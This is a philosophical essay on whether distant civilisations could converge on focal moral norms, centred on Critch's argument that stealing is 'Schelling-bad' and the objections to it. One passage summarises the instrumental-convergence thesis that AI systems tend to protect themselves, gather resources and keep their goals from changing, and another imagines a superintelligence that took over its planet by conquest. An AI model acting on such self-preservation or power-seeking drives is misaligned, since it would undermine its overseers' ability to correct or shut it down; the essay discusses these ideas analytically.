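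*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) then formally defined the problem as "label-free coordination", in which players can agree in advance on a learning algorithm but not on names for their actions or observations. The paper proved that Other-Play is not optimal, because several strategies can score equally well when the names are shuffled but still clash, and separate runs may settle on different ones. A version with a tie-breaking rule is optimal, but Treutlein and colleagues were dissatisfied with it because the research was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. Economists had run into the same problem with their meta-norms.

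Researchers later developed methods to stop private conventions from forming. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu and colleagues trained agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed, simple policy had produced them, which keeps those moves from acquiring secret meanings. More recently, researchers such as Aharon and colleagues have tested large language models on matching puzzles. These models are trained on human writing, which includes human names and landmarks, so their success is little evidence of what strangers could do.

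### A channel between the stars

Astronomers listening for other civilisations have had to look for a focal point. Early radio telescopes could search only a narrow range of frequencies for a beacon, a transmission meant to be found, so the sender and the receiver had to think of the same frequency. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959), Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested about 1,420 megahertz, a wavelength of 21 centimetres, at which hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, emits radio waves. They reasoned that radio astronomers everywhere must know this frequency and would build sensitive receivers for it early on. Wright notes that Schelling cited their choice as an example of an interstellar focal point.

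Hydrogen resembles the odd disc, because only one element can be the most common. But hydrogen in space already emits at 21 centimetres, so a beacon at that wavelength has to be distinguished from the natural background. Some astronomers would therefore multiply the frequency by a number unlikely to arise naturally, such as π. This makes a signal look artificial, but sender and receiver still have to choose the same number. Other molecules also provide candidates. In 1980, Jill Tarter and colleagues reported a search near 18 centimetres, where the hydroxyl molecule emits, and the literature now contains a long list of such "magic frequencies".

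Wright's own proposal begins with constants of physics instead of a particular substance. In 1900, Max Planck used the constant of gravitation G, the speed of light c and the quantum constant ħ to define units that, he wrote, "remain meaningful for all times and also for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". His unit of time is √(ħG/c⁵). The corresponding frequency is useless for signalling, because such a photon would have far more energy than any yet observed and could not cross space. Wright brings the energy down by multiplying it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism:

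E = E_P × αⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here E_P is the Planck energy. The formula gives a "comb" of widely spaced frequencies. The frequency at n = 13 corresponds to orange light with a wavelength of 610 nanometres. Those at n = 15 and n = 16 are radio frequencies of about 26.2 gigahertz and 191 megahertz, which existing telescopes can receive.

Constructing the comb takes a surprising number of arbitrary decisions, many of which Wright lists. Physicists write Planck's constant either as h or as ħ, which is h divided by 2π. With h, each step down the comb is a factor of about 861 instead of 137, which changes the frequencies. One could also use a quark's charge, a third of the electron's, as the unit, start from the electron's mass instead of the Planck energy, or transmit halfway between the teeth. Motion also shifts a signal's frequency, so both sides must choose the same standard of rest. Astronomers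 have suggested the cosmic background radiation, the centre of the galaxy, the neighbourhood of the Sun, and the solar system itself.

Each of these decisions makes a match less likely. If two species choose at random between h and ħ, between the electron and the quark, between whole and half steps, and among the four standards of rest, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. They have only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the same one, even if they agree on every fact of physics. The real odds may be better, since some conventions are probably more natural than others, but it is hard to know which. Even human scientists disagree about which choice is natural. Wright remarks that hydrogen seems obvious to an observational astronomer, who imagines aliens pointing radio telescopes at the same sky, while a theoretical physicist looks to the constants, because nobody can build a transmitter without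 understanding physics. He finds no very strong argument that his comb is better than the frequencies already on the list.

Astronomers can get around some of this by hedging. A sender can transmit on many frequencies at once, and the Breakthrough Listen project searches billions of channels at a time. Good guesses still help, because noise alone will sometimes look like a signal among billions of channels, and the project typically sets its threshold at 25 times the noise level. Astronomers who search only two or three chosen frequencies can take much fainter signals seriously. A civilisation that has to give one moral verdict can't hedge like this. SETI also hasn't shown that focal points work between species, since no search has found a beacon.

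### Ideas that every search would find

Two species with different notations might still arrive at the same ideas. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that we could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He reasoned that all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, so they need efficient ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember the procedures that worked.

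Minsky's other principle, sparseness, is more important here. Some ideas, such as those of arithmetic, are much simpler than anything else that does a similar job. A mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will come across arithmetic early, and it won't find a substitute nearby. Minsky supported this with an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand Turing machines, the elementary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936, starting with those that have the fewest rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted by adding one symbol at a time to a string.

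Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and the experiment is limited because he and Bobrow listed the machines in one particular notation. Still, it illustrates how searchers who begin in different places can end up together if there is only one good thing to find nearby. If the same is true of some norms, civilisations might discover them independently, as they presumably discover counting. But discovery is only the weakest sense in which a concept can be "universally attended to". Every civilisation may know that 7 is a prime number, for example, without needing to care how many sevens there are.

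### How simple is simple?

Wright hoped that a measure of simplicity shared by every tradition of physics and mathematics might one day help choose between candidates. The best-developed measure is description length, which is the length of the shortest statement of a concept in a given language. "A million zeros" briefly describes a string of a million digits, but a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.

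How briefly a concept can be expressed depends on the language. English uses one word for an aunt and two for a mother's sister. Swedish has *moster* for a mother's sister and *faster* for a father's sister, but usually covers both with the phrase *moster eller faster* ("mother's sister or father's sister"). "Aunt" is therefore shorter to express than "mother's sister" in English, but longer in Swedish.

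Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit to such differences in the 1960s. Their result, the invariance theorem, applies to languages that can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. Let L_A(x) be the description length of x in language A, and L_B(x) its description length in language B. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that for every x

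|L_A(x) − L_B(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let k be the length in bits of a program in B that translates from A. Any description in A becomes a description in B if we put the translator in front of it, so L_B(x) ≤ L_A(x) + k. A translator in the other direction, with length k′, gives L_A(x) ≤ L_B(x) + k′. The constant c is the larger of k and k′.

For long descriptions, this is nearly as good as having one language. Suppose each translator takes 1,000 bits. If x takes one million bits to describe in A and y takes two million, x also has the shorter description in B. The same holds whenever y's description in A is longer than x's by more than k + k′ bits, or 2,000 here, because x takes at most L_A(x) + k bits in B and y takes at least L_A(y) − k′.

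The theorem gives no such guarantee for short concepts. If x takes 40 bits in A and y takes 60, the gap is only 20 bits, so the theorem permits either to be shorter in B. It even permits x to take 1,040 bits there. We can also construct a language that favours any concept we like. For example, we can modify an ordinary programming language so that the single digit 0 stands for "paperclip" and every other program starts with an extra 1. The new language can still express everything the old one could, with one extra bit, and nothing in it is shorter than "paperclip".

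A fair reply is that no real mind would use such a language. Minds evolve or learn with limited space, time and materials, so they will tend to have short expressions for whatever they often need to think about. This is plausible, and it is close to Minsky's view. But if it is right, the concepts with short descriptions will be the ones that most beings have a use for, and the case for agreement will rest on that common use rather than on description length.

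Even a common language would leave too many candidates. There are 2,097,150 different strings of between 1 and 20 bits. If only one in a thousand expresses a concept that someone could value, that still leaves about 2,000 concepts, and two civilisations choosing among them at random would match one time in 2,000. Choosing the shortest string wouldn't help, because the shortest strings in a language are likely to express something like "zero" or "stop", which nobody would take for a value. The civilisations would have to look for the shortest concept worth valuing, and they can't work out from simplicity alone which concepts are worth valuing. A value needs some further feature to single it out, one that strangers can recognise without having learned it from one another.

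## How could a moral answer become focal for all civilisations?

Critch thinks strangers could recognise which norms are useful. Any civilisation that has lasted has had to protect its supplies and carry out its plans, so its members know something about which rules help and which do damage. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he argues that if one of two opposite rules is plainly more useful, and the reason is short enough for almost anyone to find, almost anyone can predict that others will name that rule.

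Critch applies this only to questions about whether some kind of conduct is good or bad. He has the strangers tell the two words apart by their effect on behaviour, since calling conduct "good" tends to encourage it and calling it "bad" tends to discourage it. Beings with very different ideas of goodness could still use this test, because it doesn't define goodness. The verdicts are also pro tanto, meaning they count for or against an act to some extent but other considerations may outweigh them. For example, lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding may be the right thing to do, even though the fact that it is a lie counts against it.

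### A question about everyone's answer

Let Q be a multiple-choice question and P a population of beings. Critch's Schelling question, S(P,Q), is roughly this:

*What would be the most common answer in P if its members answered Q separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer?*

The cosmic version, C(Q), is S(G,Q), where G is a population that takes in every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation.

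S(P,Q) can be easier to answer than Q. "Is Asia big?" is strange on its own, since Asia is smaller than the Pacific and tiny compared with the Sun. But people who have to give the same answer as many strangers will readily say yes.

The question has an answer even if nobody plays this game. Critch compares it to walking past a cliff and thinking that you would drown if you fell, which can be true even though you don't fall. Wei Dai at first took him to be assuming that real civilisations are trying to agree, and Critch replied that only the imagined respondents are. Distant beings' lack of common knowledge is therefore not an objection. But a conclusion about imagined respondents who all want to agree may tell us little about real civilisations that don't.

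Critch also argues that C(Q) nearly always has an answer, because an exact tie is very unlikely. If 50.1% of the population would say "good", then "good" is the answer, whether or not anyone can work it out. That is correct, but an answer can be the Schelling answer by definition and still be of little use as a focal point. At 50.1%, two random respondents would match 50.0002% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing coins.

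### The argument about stealing

Critch's main example is stealing. He defines it as violating, without permission, the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination, in a way that "predictably destabilizes anticipations of control and possession". The definition leaves out stable predation and parasitism, where everyone involved can anticipate who will take what. It also doesn't assume private property. The members of a commune may own everything jointly, but they still need to know that the tractor will be there when they plan to plough.

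He then argues in five steps that "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer:

1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Any being or group with plans, resources and boundaries needs some of them to stay stable. Even in a bacterium, the chemical pathways must not interfere with each other too much, and computer programs can crash if they ignore each other's claims on memory. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore probably develop some norm against stealing.
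2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good" as the dominant, openly endorsed norm. Every part of such a civilisation would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies against every other part. The apparent exceptions either have no internal divisions or give "stealing" another meaning.
3. Beings who think about the question will easily notice this difference between the two cases.
4. Beings who are trying to match will expect one another to notice it, so they will converge on the answer with the simple argument behind it.
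5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer that a very diverse population would most predictably give.

The norm against stealing is also scale-invariant, meaning that it is useful between individuals, between groups, and between groups of groups. Critch thinks this helps in two ways. Civilisations with such norms tend to grow larger, and so make up more of the population. They can also extend the norm to larger groups, for example by holding that norms against stealing are good at every scale, which gives members a reason to stop their own group from robbing its neighbours.

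The most secure part of this argument is the claim that a civilisation needs some stable expectations about resources. It is harder to know how many minds would notice the contrast. Suppose a share a of the population notices it and answers "bad", while everyone else tosses a coin. Then (1 + a)/2 of the population says "bad", and two random respondents match with probability (1 + a²)/2. If only 10% notice, 55% say "bad", but two respondents match just 50.5% of the time. If 90% notice, 95% say "bad" and two respondents match 90.5% of the time. Critch's conclusion about the most common answer therefore holds even if few people notice the contrast, but "bad" becomes a strong focal point only if most of them do.

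Critch gives a parallel argument for trade. By "Pareto-positive trade" he means an exchange that helps each party to survive, grow or reproduce. The parts of a civilisation rarely start with the best division of resources, so some exchange will nearly always help them, and what helps the parts usually helps the whole. A civilisation that discouraged every exchange of this kind would struggle to grow. Critch's verdict applies only when all else is equal, so it doesn't cover a deal that benefits two factories but poisons a river. He also mentions cancer, in which some cells thrive at the body's expense, and points out that it tends to kill its host. This argument seems at least as safe as the one about stealing, mainly because Pareto-positive trade by definition benefits everyone who trades.

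### Strength in numbers

Critch says that a larger population makes convergence easier. Suppose you have arranged to meet a friend in Paris tomorrow, but neither of you has named a place or time. If you have lost your phone, you can't tell whether she knows that you are guessing, because she may have sent you directions and be waiting there. If the network is down across the city and everyone knows it, you can both head for the obvious spot. Critch then adds ten randomly chosen people, all trying to end up in the largest group, and expects you to feel more confident of finding that group.

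Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose 60% of a population lean towards "bad", and that respondents simply answer as they lean, independently of one another. With three respondents, the majority says "bad" if all three do or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With eleven respondents the probability is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98. A large crowd therefore makes it much easier to predict which answer will win, but the probability that any two members agree stays at 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

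To do better, respondents must intend to match. If they all knew that "bad" was the most common answer, they would all say "bad" and every pair would match. A weaker assumption gives nearly the same result. Suppose each respondent can picture their own random sample of eleven others and gives the answer that most of those eleven would give. Respondents who think a step further picture eleven people who are already doing this, and so on.

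| How people answer | Share saying "bad" | Chance that two match |
|---|---|---|
| As they lean | 60% | 52% |
| With the majority of eleven such people | 75% | 63% |
| With the majority of eleven people who answer as in the row above | 97% | 94% |
| One step further | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A modest lead grows into near-unanimous agreement in three steps, much as "rose" could overtake "tulip" when people tried to name the same flower as each other. The process amplifies whichever answer is ahead, so if only 40% had leaned towards "bad", the same steps would have led almost everyone to "good".

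Critch's "Schelling participation effect" also accounts for people's decisions about whether to take part. Walking across Paris takes time, so a cautious person may go only if she has at least a 70% chance of finding the largest group. By the figures above, she would stay at home if three others were guessing, but go if eleven were. Her going makes the group larger, which may persuade someone slightly more cautious to go too. Critch says the effect needs a minimum of confidence to start. He says he has posed questions like this to groups of strangers of various sizes, but the essay gives no tallies to compare with Schelling's.

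In the moral case, settling on an answer corresponds to setting out across the city. Critch imagines someone who concludes that she understands how 10% of respondents would answer, and that nine in ten of those would say "stealing is bad". If she reached this conclusion by simple reasoning, she can expect others to reach it too and be guided by it, which makes her more confident about the remaining respondents. But the respondents she understands best are probably the ones most like her, which would make their answers weak evidence about the rest.

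### Errors that people have in common

Larger numbers help only if people's errors are at least partly independent. One reader of the essay doubted that visitors to Paris would meet at the Eiffel Tower, and guessed that more of them would choose an airport. If he is right, adding a thousand visitors makes the airport more certain to be the most common choice. Someone who expects everyone to choose the tower would then grow more confident in a wrong prediction as the group gets larger.

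Suppose that people who reason about other civilisations all rely on the same background assumptions. There is a 75% chance that these assumptions favour the right answer, in which case each person answers correctly with probability 0.7. If the assumptions mislead, that probability falls to 0.3. Overall, each person is still right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), as before.

| Number of people | Majority right, if errors are independent | Majority right, if people rely on the same assumptions |
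|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

If people share assumptions, the majority of even a million of them would be right only 75% of the time, because adding more people doesn't correct a mistake they are all inclined to make. Any two of them would also agree 58% of the time instead of 52%, so their agreement would look slightly more impressive.

Critch says that the diversity of a cosmic population dilutes local quirks. This may be true of the population itself, but nobody on Earth can sample it. A person who pictures 101 alien civilisations uses the same human imagination for all of them, so picturing more civilisations may not dilute that person's quirks.

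He warns that we may project our intuitions onto imagined aliens, and suggests two safeguards. The first is to ask which norms a civilisation needs in order to function, rather than what aliens might like. The second is to look for cases where the method contradicts our intuitions. As a speculative example, he suggests it is probably Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences with moral value, which he believes goes against popular opinion. Both safeguards are sensible, but the first is more helpful, because biology and engineering provide some evidence about function that doesn't come from moral intuition. Humans still have to judge what counts as functioning, though, so the safeguards reduce the risk of projecting our intuitions but don't remove it.

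### How the circle closes

The right answer to S(P,Q) is whatever most respondents take the right answer to be. Circular conditions like this can sometimes be resolved without an endless regress. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a 2026 explainer, describes a program called FairBot that plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma after reading a description of its opponent's behaviour. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do cooperate.

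The usual proof relies on Löb's theorem, an older result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* states Payor's Lemma for a group deciding whether to cooperate, but the same six steps work for a group settling on a verdict if x stands for "everyone in the group answers 'bad'". If the group will answer "bad" once it has proved that a proof of x would lead everyone to answer "bad", then it can prove that everyone answers "bad".

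Besides ordinary logic, the steps need only two rules. Under necessitation, if the group has proved A, it can also prove □A, which means "the group can prove A". Distributivity lets the group infer □A → □B from □(A → B).

A group with the opposite disposition would reach "good" by the same steps, so the reason to expect "bad" has to come from the argument about what stealing does to a civilisation. A consistent group can't have both dispositions, because it would then prove that everyone answers both "good" and "bad".

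The lemma also doesn't settle whether a group should have the disposition. A reader of the post *Comparing Payor & Löb* commented that being willing to bring something about because you believe it will happen is harmful fatalism if the thing is bad. A group whose members all prove that they will go to war, and do so because they proved it, also satisfies the logic.

Real beings are also seldom certain about each other, while the lemma is about proofs. People have tried to extend it to probabilities. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* gives a proof but does not confirm that its assumptions are reasonable, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* has a framing that its author later called "somewhat confused". Even a sound extension would give no evidence that any actual civilisation has a norm against stealing, or would act on one.

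### When a simple argument misleads

Critch gives an example in which relying on simple reasons leads to the wrong answer. Suppose that 10% of the population thinks some conduct is good for a simple reason, 20% thinks it is bad for a simple reason, and 70% thinks it is good for a reason that is hard to understand. In an ordinary poll, "good" would win by 80% to 20%. But someone who can follow only the simple reasons will count 10% for "good" and 20% for "bad", and will guess "bad".

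The Schelling answer depends on whether those who understand the difficult reason can rely on each other to answer "good". Suppose that everyone else, including the 10%, follows the simple reasons and answers "bad". Then "good" wins only if more than five-sevenths of the 70% choose it. If they suspect that too many of them will answer "bad" to be safe, each does better to answer "bad" too, even though nearly everyone thinks the conduct is good. Observant players faced the same choice in Blume and Gneezy's experiment with the divided disc, where noticing the unique sector was useful only if enough others had noticed it.

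Critch suggests that more successful civilisations may be better at understanding and selecting norms, which would favour "good". This is plausible, but it is in tension with the rest of his case, which relies on simple arguments because everyone can find them. Here the most capable civilisations would have to find and trust a difficult one. We also can't tell from Earth whether we have missed a difficult argument, and Critch acknowledges that he hasn't ruled one out for stealing. He speculates that scale invariance might one day support a proof covering arguments of every length, but he doesn't offer one.

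The problem is worse for questions that are tied to human life. Critch considers whether it is good or bad to punish a man for having a loving sexual relationship with another man. He guesses that the punishment is cosmically Schelling-bad, but he is less sure of this than of his answer about stealing, because the question involves sex, love and maleness, which other civilisations may not have. For a question like this, there may be no simple reason that everyone can find.

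### Does the definition contain the conclusion?

Critch intends the basic argument against stealing to be easy, because a long or subtle one would be a poor starting point for strangers. He acknowledges that it can seem trivial, since hardly anyone would deny that stealing is bad if it means taking things without permission in a way that upsets people's expectations. He thinks the interesting part is how strangers build confidence from that starting point.

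Critch's reply works as a defence of the focal point, because a respondent who wants to match strangers should welcome an answer that is nearly true by definition. But a verdict may settle less when it is easier to agree on. For example, a family that has farmed a field for thirty years and a company that holds the title deed might each accuse the other of taking what isn't theirs, while both sincerely say that stealing is bad. Two civilisations could likewise agree on Critch's norm and still disagree about every particular case of taking, because they expect different people to control things. Critch grants that we won't easily agree on exceptions such as war or emergencies. Civilisations may also disagree about what counts as stealing in the first place, so their agreement that it is bad has less content than the word "stealing" suggests.

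### Stealing from outsiders

One commenter imagined a civilisation that forbids theft among its members but willingly robs everyone else. He accepted that its members could recognise "stealing is bad" as the Schelling answer, but objected that they would find the question unnatural because it combines two things they keep separate. He argued that splitting the question would produce much more natural agreement that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good.

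Critch agreed that we should try splitting questions this way, but he rejected the second answer. He said that one group stealing from another is just stealing at the next scale up, where the groups belong to a larger system that can flourish through trade or perish through internal strife. He conceded that if the question were whether it is *better* to steal from outsiders or insiders, the Schelling answer might be outsiders.

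His reply is a fairly strong objection to the claim that "good" would be focal. In a cosmic population, every civilisation is an outsider to nearly all the others. A respondent who says that robbing outsiders is good is predicting that the others will endorse a rule that allows others, including her, to rob them all. She may like the rule when her side does the robbing, but that is a poor reason to expect strangers to name it.

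It is less clear that "bad" would be strongly focal. Critch's argument depends on there being a larger system that is harmed when its members steal from each other. Neighbouring tribes that trade every summer belong to such a system, but a fleet that meets a weak planet once and never returns may not. The commenter also pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so conflict between nations may be harder to escape than conflict between people. Critch replies that benefits at one scale should count for little because very large civilisations have a disproportionate influence on the answer. This reply depends on how the population is weighted.

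Another commenter asked about stealing from civilisations with which we have no causal contact, and wasn't sure that Critch had given any argument for calling this "bad" rather than "good". Critch expects that we will eventually settle on a notion of causation that doesn't treat such civilisations as a special case. So far this is only a prediction, and the commenter's own suggestion seems more useful. Successful civilisations may extend the norms they learned from dealing with neighbours, as a person who has learned not to steal from shops may also not steal from an unattended stall.

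### A civilisation with no use for the word

Wei Dai's objection starts from his own work with AI coding agents, programs that carry out programming tasks with some independence. He often "kills" them and "steals" from them, by shutting down an agent that has gone wrong and taking back its resources, and the agents do the same to their sub-agents. He then imagines a civilisation of countless such agents, all aligned to a central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Such a civilisation might hold that stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or the question might never come up.

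Dai concludes that the norm against stealing depends on two contingent facts. The first is that humans can't align one another, so our values conflict and we have reasons to steal. The second is that a thief's gains are limited, because he can't create loyal agents to make full use of what he takes.

Critch replied by asking where one agent ends and another begins. A coding agent produces its output in small pieces called tokens, and Dai could take over after any of them. Critch thought it would be strange to call the program a separate agent if Dai did this after more than half of the tokens. If Dai rarely did it, Critch wanted to know why. Another participant, Raemon, added that coding agents currently have no resource boundaries or rights, so taking something back from them doesn't fit Critch's definition. Critch called this an important point.

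These replies deal with the claim that such a civilisation would think stealing is good. When a central authority moves resources between agents that all accept its decisions, it isn't stealing from them, any more than you steal from your left pocket by moving a coin to your right. The conquests are closer to stealing, but they raise the earlier question of how the civilisation treats outsiders.

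Dai's main point was that stealing may not be a salient idea for most civilisations. Critch says he didn't choose the example because it matters to humans. He had been working on the boundaries between agents and their environments, noticed that agents that persist tend to have their boundaries respected, and looked for a word for taking something across a boundary. This explains how he came to the concept, but it doesn't answer Dai, because a concept can come from abstract work and still not be salient to most civilisations.

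In Critch's favour, everyone in the imagined game receives the same question, so Dai's civilisation would have to answer, and it might work out that beings with separate interests would say "bad". But if it can't work that out, it might toss a coin. Suppose 60% of the population consists of civilisations that do this, while the other 40% say "bad". "Bad" would then win with 70% of the answers, but two respondents picked at random would match only 58% of the time. If the 60% instead had a positive reason to say "good", "good" would win. Dai's objection doesn't show that the answer is "good", but it is a reason to be less confident that "bad" is strongly focal, and Critch's replies don't remove that reason.

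### Knowing the answer and acting on it

A civilisation that robs its neighbours may recognise that "stealing is bad" is the answer everyone would give, and may even endorse the norm by preaching it, without following it. Critch uses "norm" broadly enough to include "It's good to ingest 3g of uranium mixed with applesauce". Dai reasonably found this usage confusing, since "cosmic norm" sounds like a rule that most of the cosmos follows.

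Critch leaves open the gap between "is" (a norm is focal) and "ought" (we should obey it), but he offers practical reasons to take focal norms into account. An agent that follows simple, widely recognisable norms may find more partners and avoid constant conflict, and Earth may look like a civilisation worth cooperating with. These are good reasons for an agent whose conduct others can observe or predict, but a thief who is certain that nobody will ever discover or foresee his theft gets none of these benefits.

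Focal answers can also reflect power. A critic of the essay imagined asking passers-by in a dictatorship how the state should treat someone who opposes it. "Execute him" might be both the safe answer and the focal one. Each passer-by might be privately horrified yet correctly expect the others to say it. Distant civilisations may find it harder to coerce one another, but the critic doubted that this helps much. He argued that if they can affect each other enough for the cosmic answer to matter, they can probably also make threats, for example by simulating things that another civilisation hates.

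*Coalition Dynamics as Morality*, an essay on the game theory of ethics, raises a similar worry about cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can force one another into strange patterns of behaviour, and the best strategy depends on what sort of universe they are in. A player caught in such a pattern may have strong practical reasons to go along with it, just as a shopkeeper may have to pay a protection racket.

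Critch's reply successfully defends his claim, because he never says that recognising a norm obliges anyone to follow it. So someone who asks whether stealing is wrong still needs a moral reason, such as the harm to the victim. She learns from the Schelling answer what strangers would probably say, but that matters to her choice only as far as she cares about their verdict or expects them to act on it.

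## Which values are the leading candidates, and what qualifies them?

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch's most detailed example is the judgement that stealing is bad. He also expects strangers to call lying and killing bad, and to call honesty, healing and mutually beneficial trade good. Other writers would add knowledge, happiness or tolerance. Nobody can check these lists against a sample of civilisations, so each entry is only as credible as the reasons for including it.

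### Six criteria

The values worth looking for are consensus values, where many civilisations value the same thing regardless of where it exists or who produces it. Idiosyncratic values are held by only one civilisation or very few. A good candidate for a consensus value should meet six criteria.

1. It has a short description. Strangers can't converge on an idea that few of them would ever think of. Since length depends partly on the language, small differences count for little.
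2. It doesn't depend on one species' biology. Beings that reproduce by copying themselves would have no view on fidelity in marriage.
3. A common cause produces it. If most civilisations face something that tends to give rise to the value, such as scarcity, it should appear again and again. Otherwise two civilisations would share it only by luck.
4. A short argument favours it over its opposite. Tradition and novelty are both simple ideas, but anyone could make a brief case for either.
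5. It is scale-invariant, like the norm against stealing. A value that works only in small bands will lose its hold as a civilisation grows.
6. It is agent-neutral, which means that one civilisation's act can satisfy another's value.

Agent-neutrality is the easiest of these to overlook, because people can use the same words for wants that conflict. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed perfectly, since both wanted Milan. But each wanted Milan for himself, and they fought over it for much of their reigns. If both had wanted Milan to be well governed, either could have satisfied the other by governing it well.

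In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example. Suppose every existing superintelligence has the preference "I want high reward". Building another one with that preference might do them little good, and they might rather have a newcomer that wants *them* to get high reward.

Suppose two civilisations each make ten sculptures. If both care how many sculptures exist anywhere, each counts twenty, but if each cares only about its own, it counts ten and has no reason to welcome the other's work. The same distinction applies to rules of conduct. Oesterheld observes that many people who avoid lying also strongly dislike it when others lie, so honesty elsewhere gives them something they want, while someone who cares only about not lying herself gains nothing from it.

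If every civilisation already devoted everything to the same agent-neutral value, none would have anything to trade. Oesterheld notes that cooperation would then change their behaviour only where they needed to coordinate. A consensus value is most useful for trade when civilisations hold it alongside other values and would otherwise neglect it. Agent-neutrality matters less for a focal verdict, since Francis and Charles could both have said that seizing cities is bad.

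### Boundaries and consent

Critch's leading candidate is respect for boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, in a way that doesn't depend entirely on the system's own judgement. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders.

The gap concerns what happens when talks fail. We can double all the numbers in a utility function, or add ten to each, without changing the preferences they represent, so the function has no natural zero. Theories of bargaining need a starting point of this kind, called the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Suppose A and B are dividing $100 and each values money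 in proportion to the amount. If A's fallback is worth d_A and B's is worth d_B, A's share is

x = (100 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

If A and B are splitting $100 and both can walk away with nothing lost, each gets $50. If A can threaten to do $40 of damage to B's house when the talks fail, B's fallback drops to −$40 and A gets $70. Each party's fallback therefore has to be safe from the other party, or the stronger side can lower it. Critch points out that a home serves as a safe fallback when custom protects it. To find each party's fallback, he would look first for a strong physical membrane, then for a convention that protects it, and finally for a convention the parties would have agreed to before knowing which side they would be on.

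The best case for boundaries is that any two parties who bargain need some idea of what belongs to whom before they start, and that need doesn't depend on having skin or a house. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on Critch's post, objected that other fields had understood the importance of boundaries for years, for example in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Critch agreed, and said he had meant fields that rely on utility theory, such as economics. Kulveit's criticism slightly strengthens the case for boundaries, since a concept that several fields have found useful is probably easy to find, though all of those fields are human.

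For Critch, respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He contrasts the norm that you should get my consent before entering my home with a norm that you should look up each season's fashions and copy them. Many people find the fashion norm shallower, and he claims this is because only the consent norm concerns a boundary. He puts off arguing for this claim. A simpler explanation is that breaking into someone's home does more harm than dressing unfashionably. Hardly anyone would think that asking before you borrow a pen matters more than pulling a stranger's child out of a pond, even though only asking for the pen concerns a boundary.

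Critch extends the norm to space. Aliens should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth, and civilisations out of causal contact should get it before they fill our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. (Somebody here would have to build the copies, since nothing can make the journey.)

The main problem with boundaries is that they are nested. A state that imprisons its critics has a border, but the prisoners' bodies and homes have boundaries too. Neighbours can't free the prisoners without crossing the border, and they can't work out from the norm alone which boundary should take priority. Another commenter on the post said that boundaries typically need openings to be useful, as when a cell takes in food. Strangers would therefore have to agree on which crossings to allow, and that takes longer to describe than a ban on all crossings.

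### Survival, resources and knowledge

Many civilisations are likely to value survival, since beings that don't care about it tend not to last. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, because those means help achieve nearly any goal. His list includes self-preservation, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to count grains of sand will both do better if they keep running, have energy and understand how the world works.

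Some philosophers think the tendency is weaker than this. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) modelled agents with randomly drawn preferences and found only modest biases, for example towards keeping later choices open. Even so, the case that a common cause leads civilisations to share a value is stronger for survival and resources than for most other candidates.

But civilisations can want the same means for different ends, and those that never meet can trade only by promoting each other's ends. If A wants fuel for the sake of something else, B should produce that other thing instead of fuel. Each civilisation also wants survival and fuel for itself, so wherever two can reach each other, wanting the same thing gives them a reason to fight.

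Critch has suggested what is effectively a neutral version. He argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they won't have agreed on rules against their own existence. This supports a norm of letting others live, which is close to his norms against killing and invasion. But it is much weaker than a shared value, because a civilisation could follow it without ever using resources to keep a stranger alive.

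Knowledge is a better candidate, because using a theorem doesn't use it up. Two civilisations can both want a proof to exist somewhere without coming into conflict. But they share this value only if they want understanding for its own sake, and not just for practical uses such as building better engines. People do sometimes come to value knowledge this way, as human mathematicians do when they spend their careers on problems with no foreseeable application. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that other civilisations know a lot, but not that they care whether anyone else does. It also doesn't show how often they come to value knowledge for its own sake.

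### Well-being and the reduction of suffering

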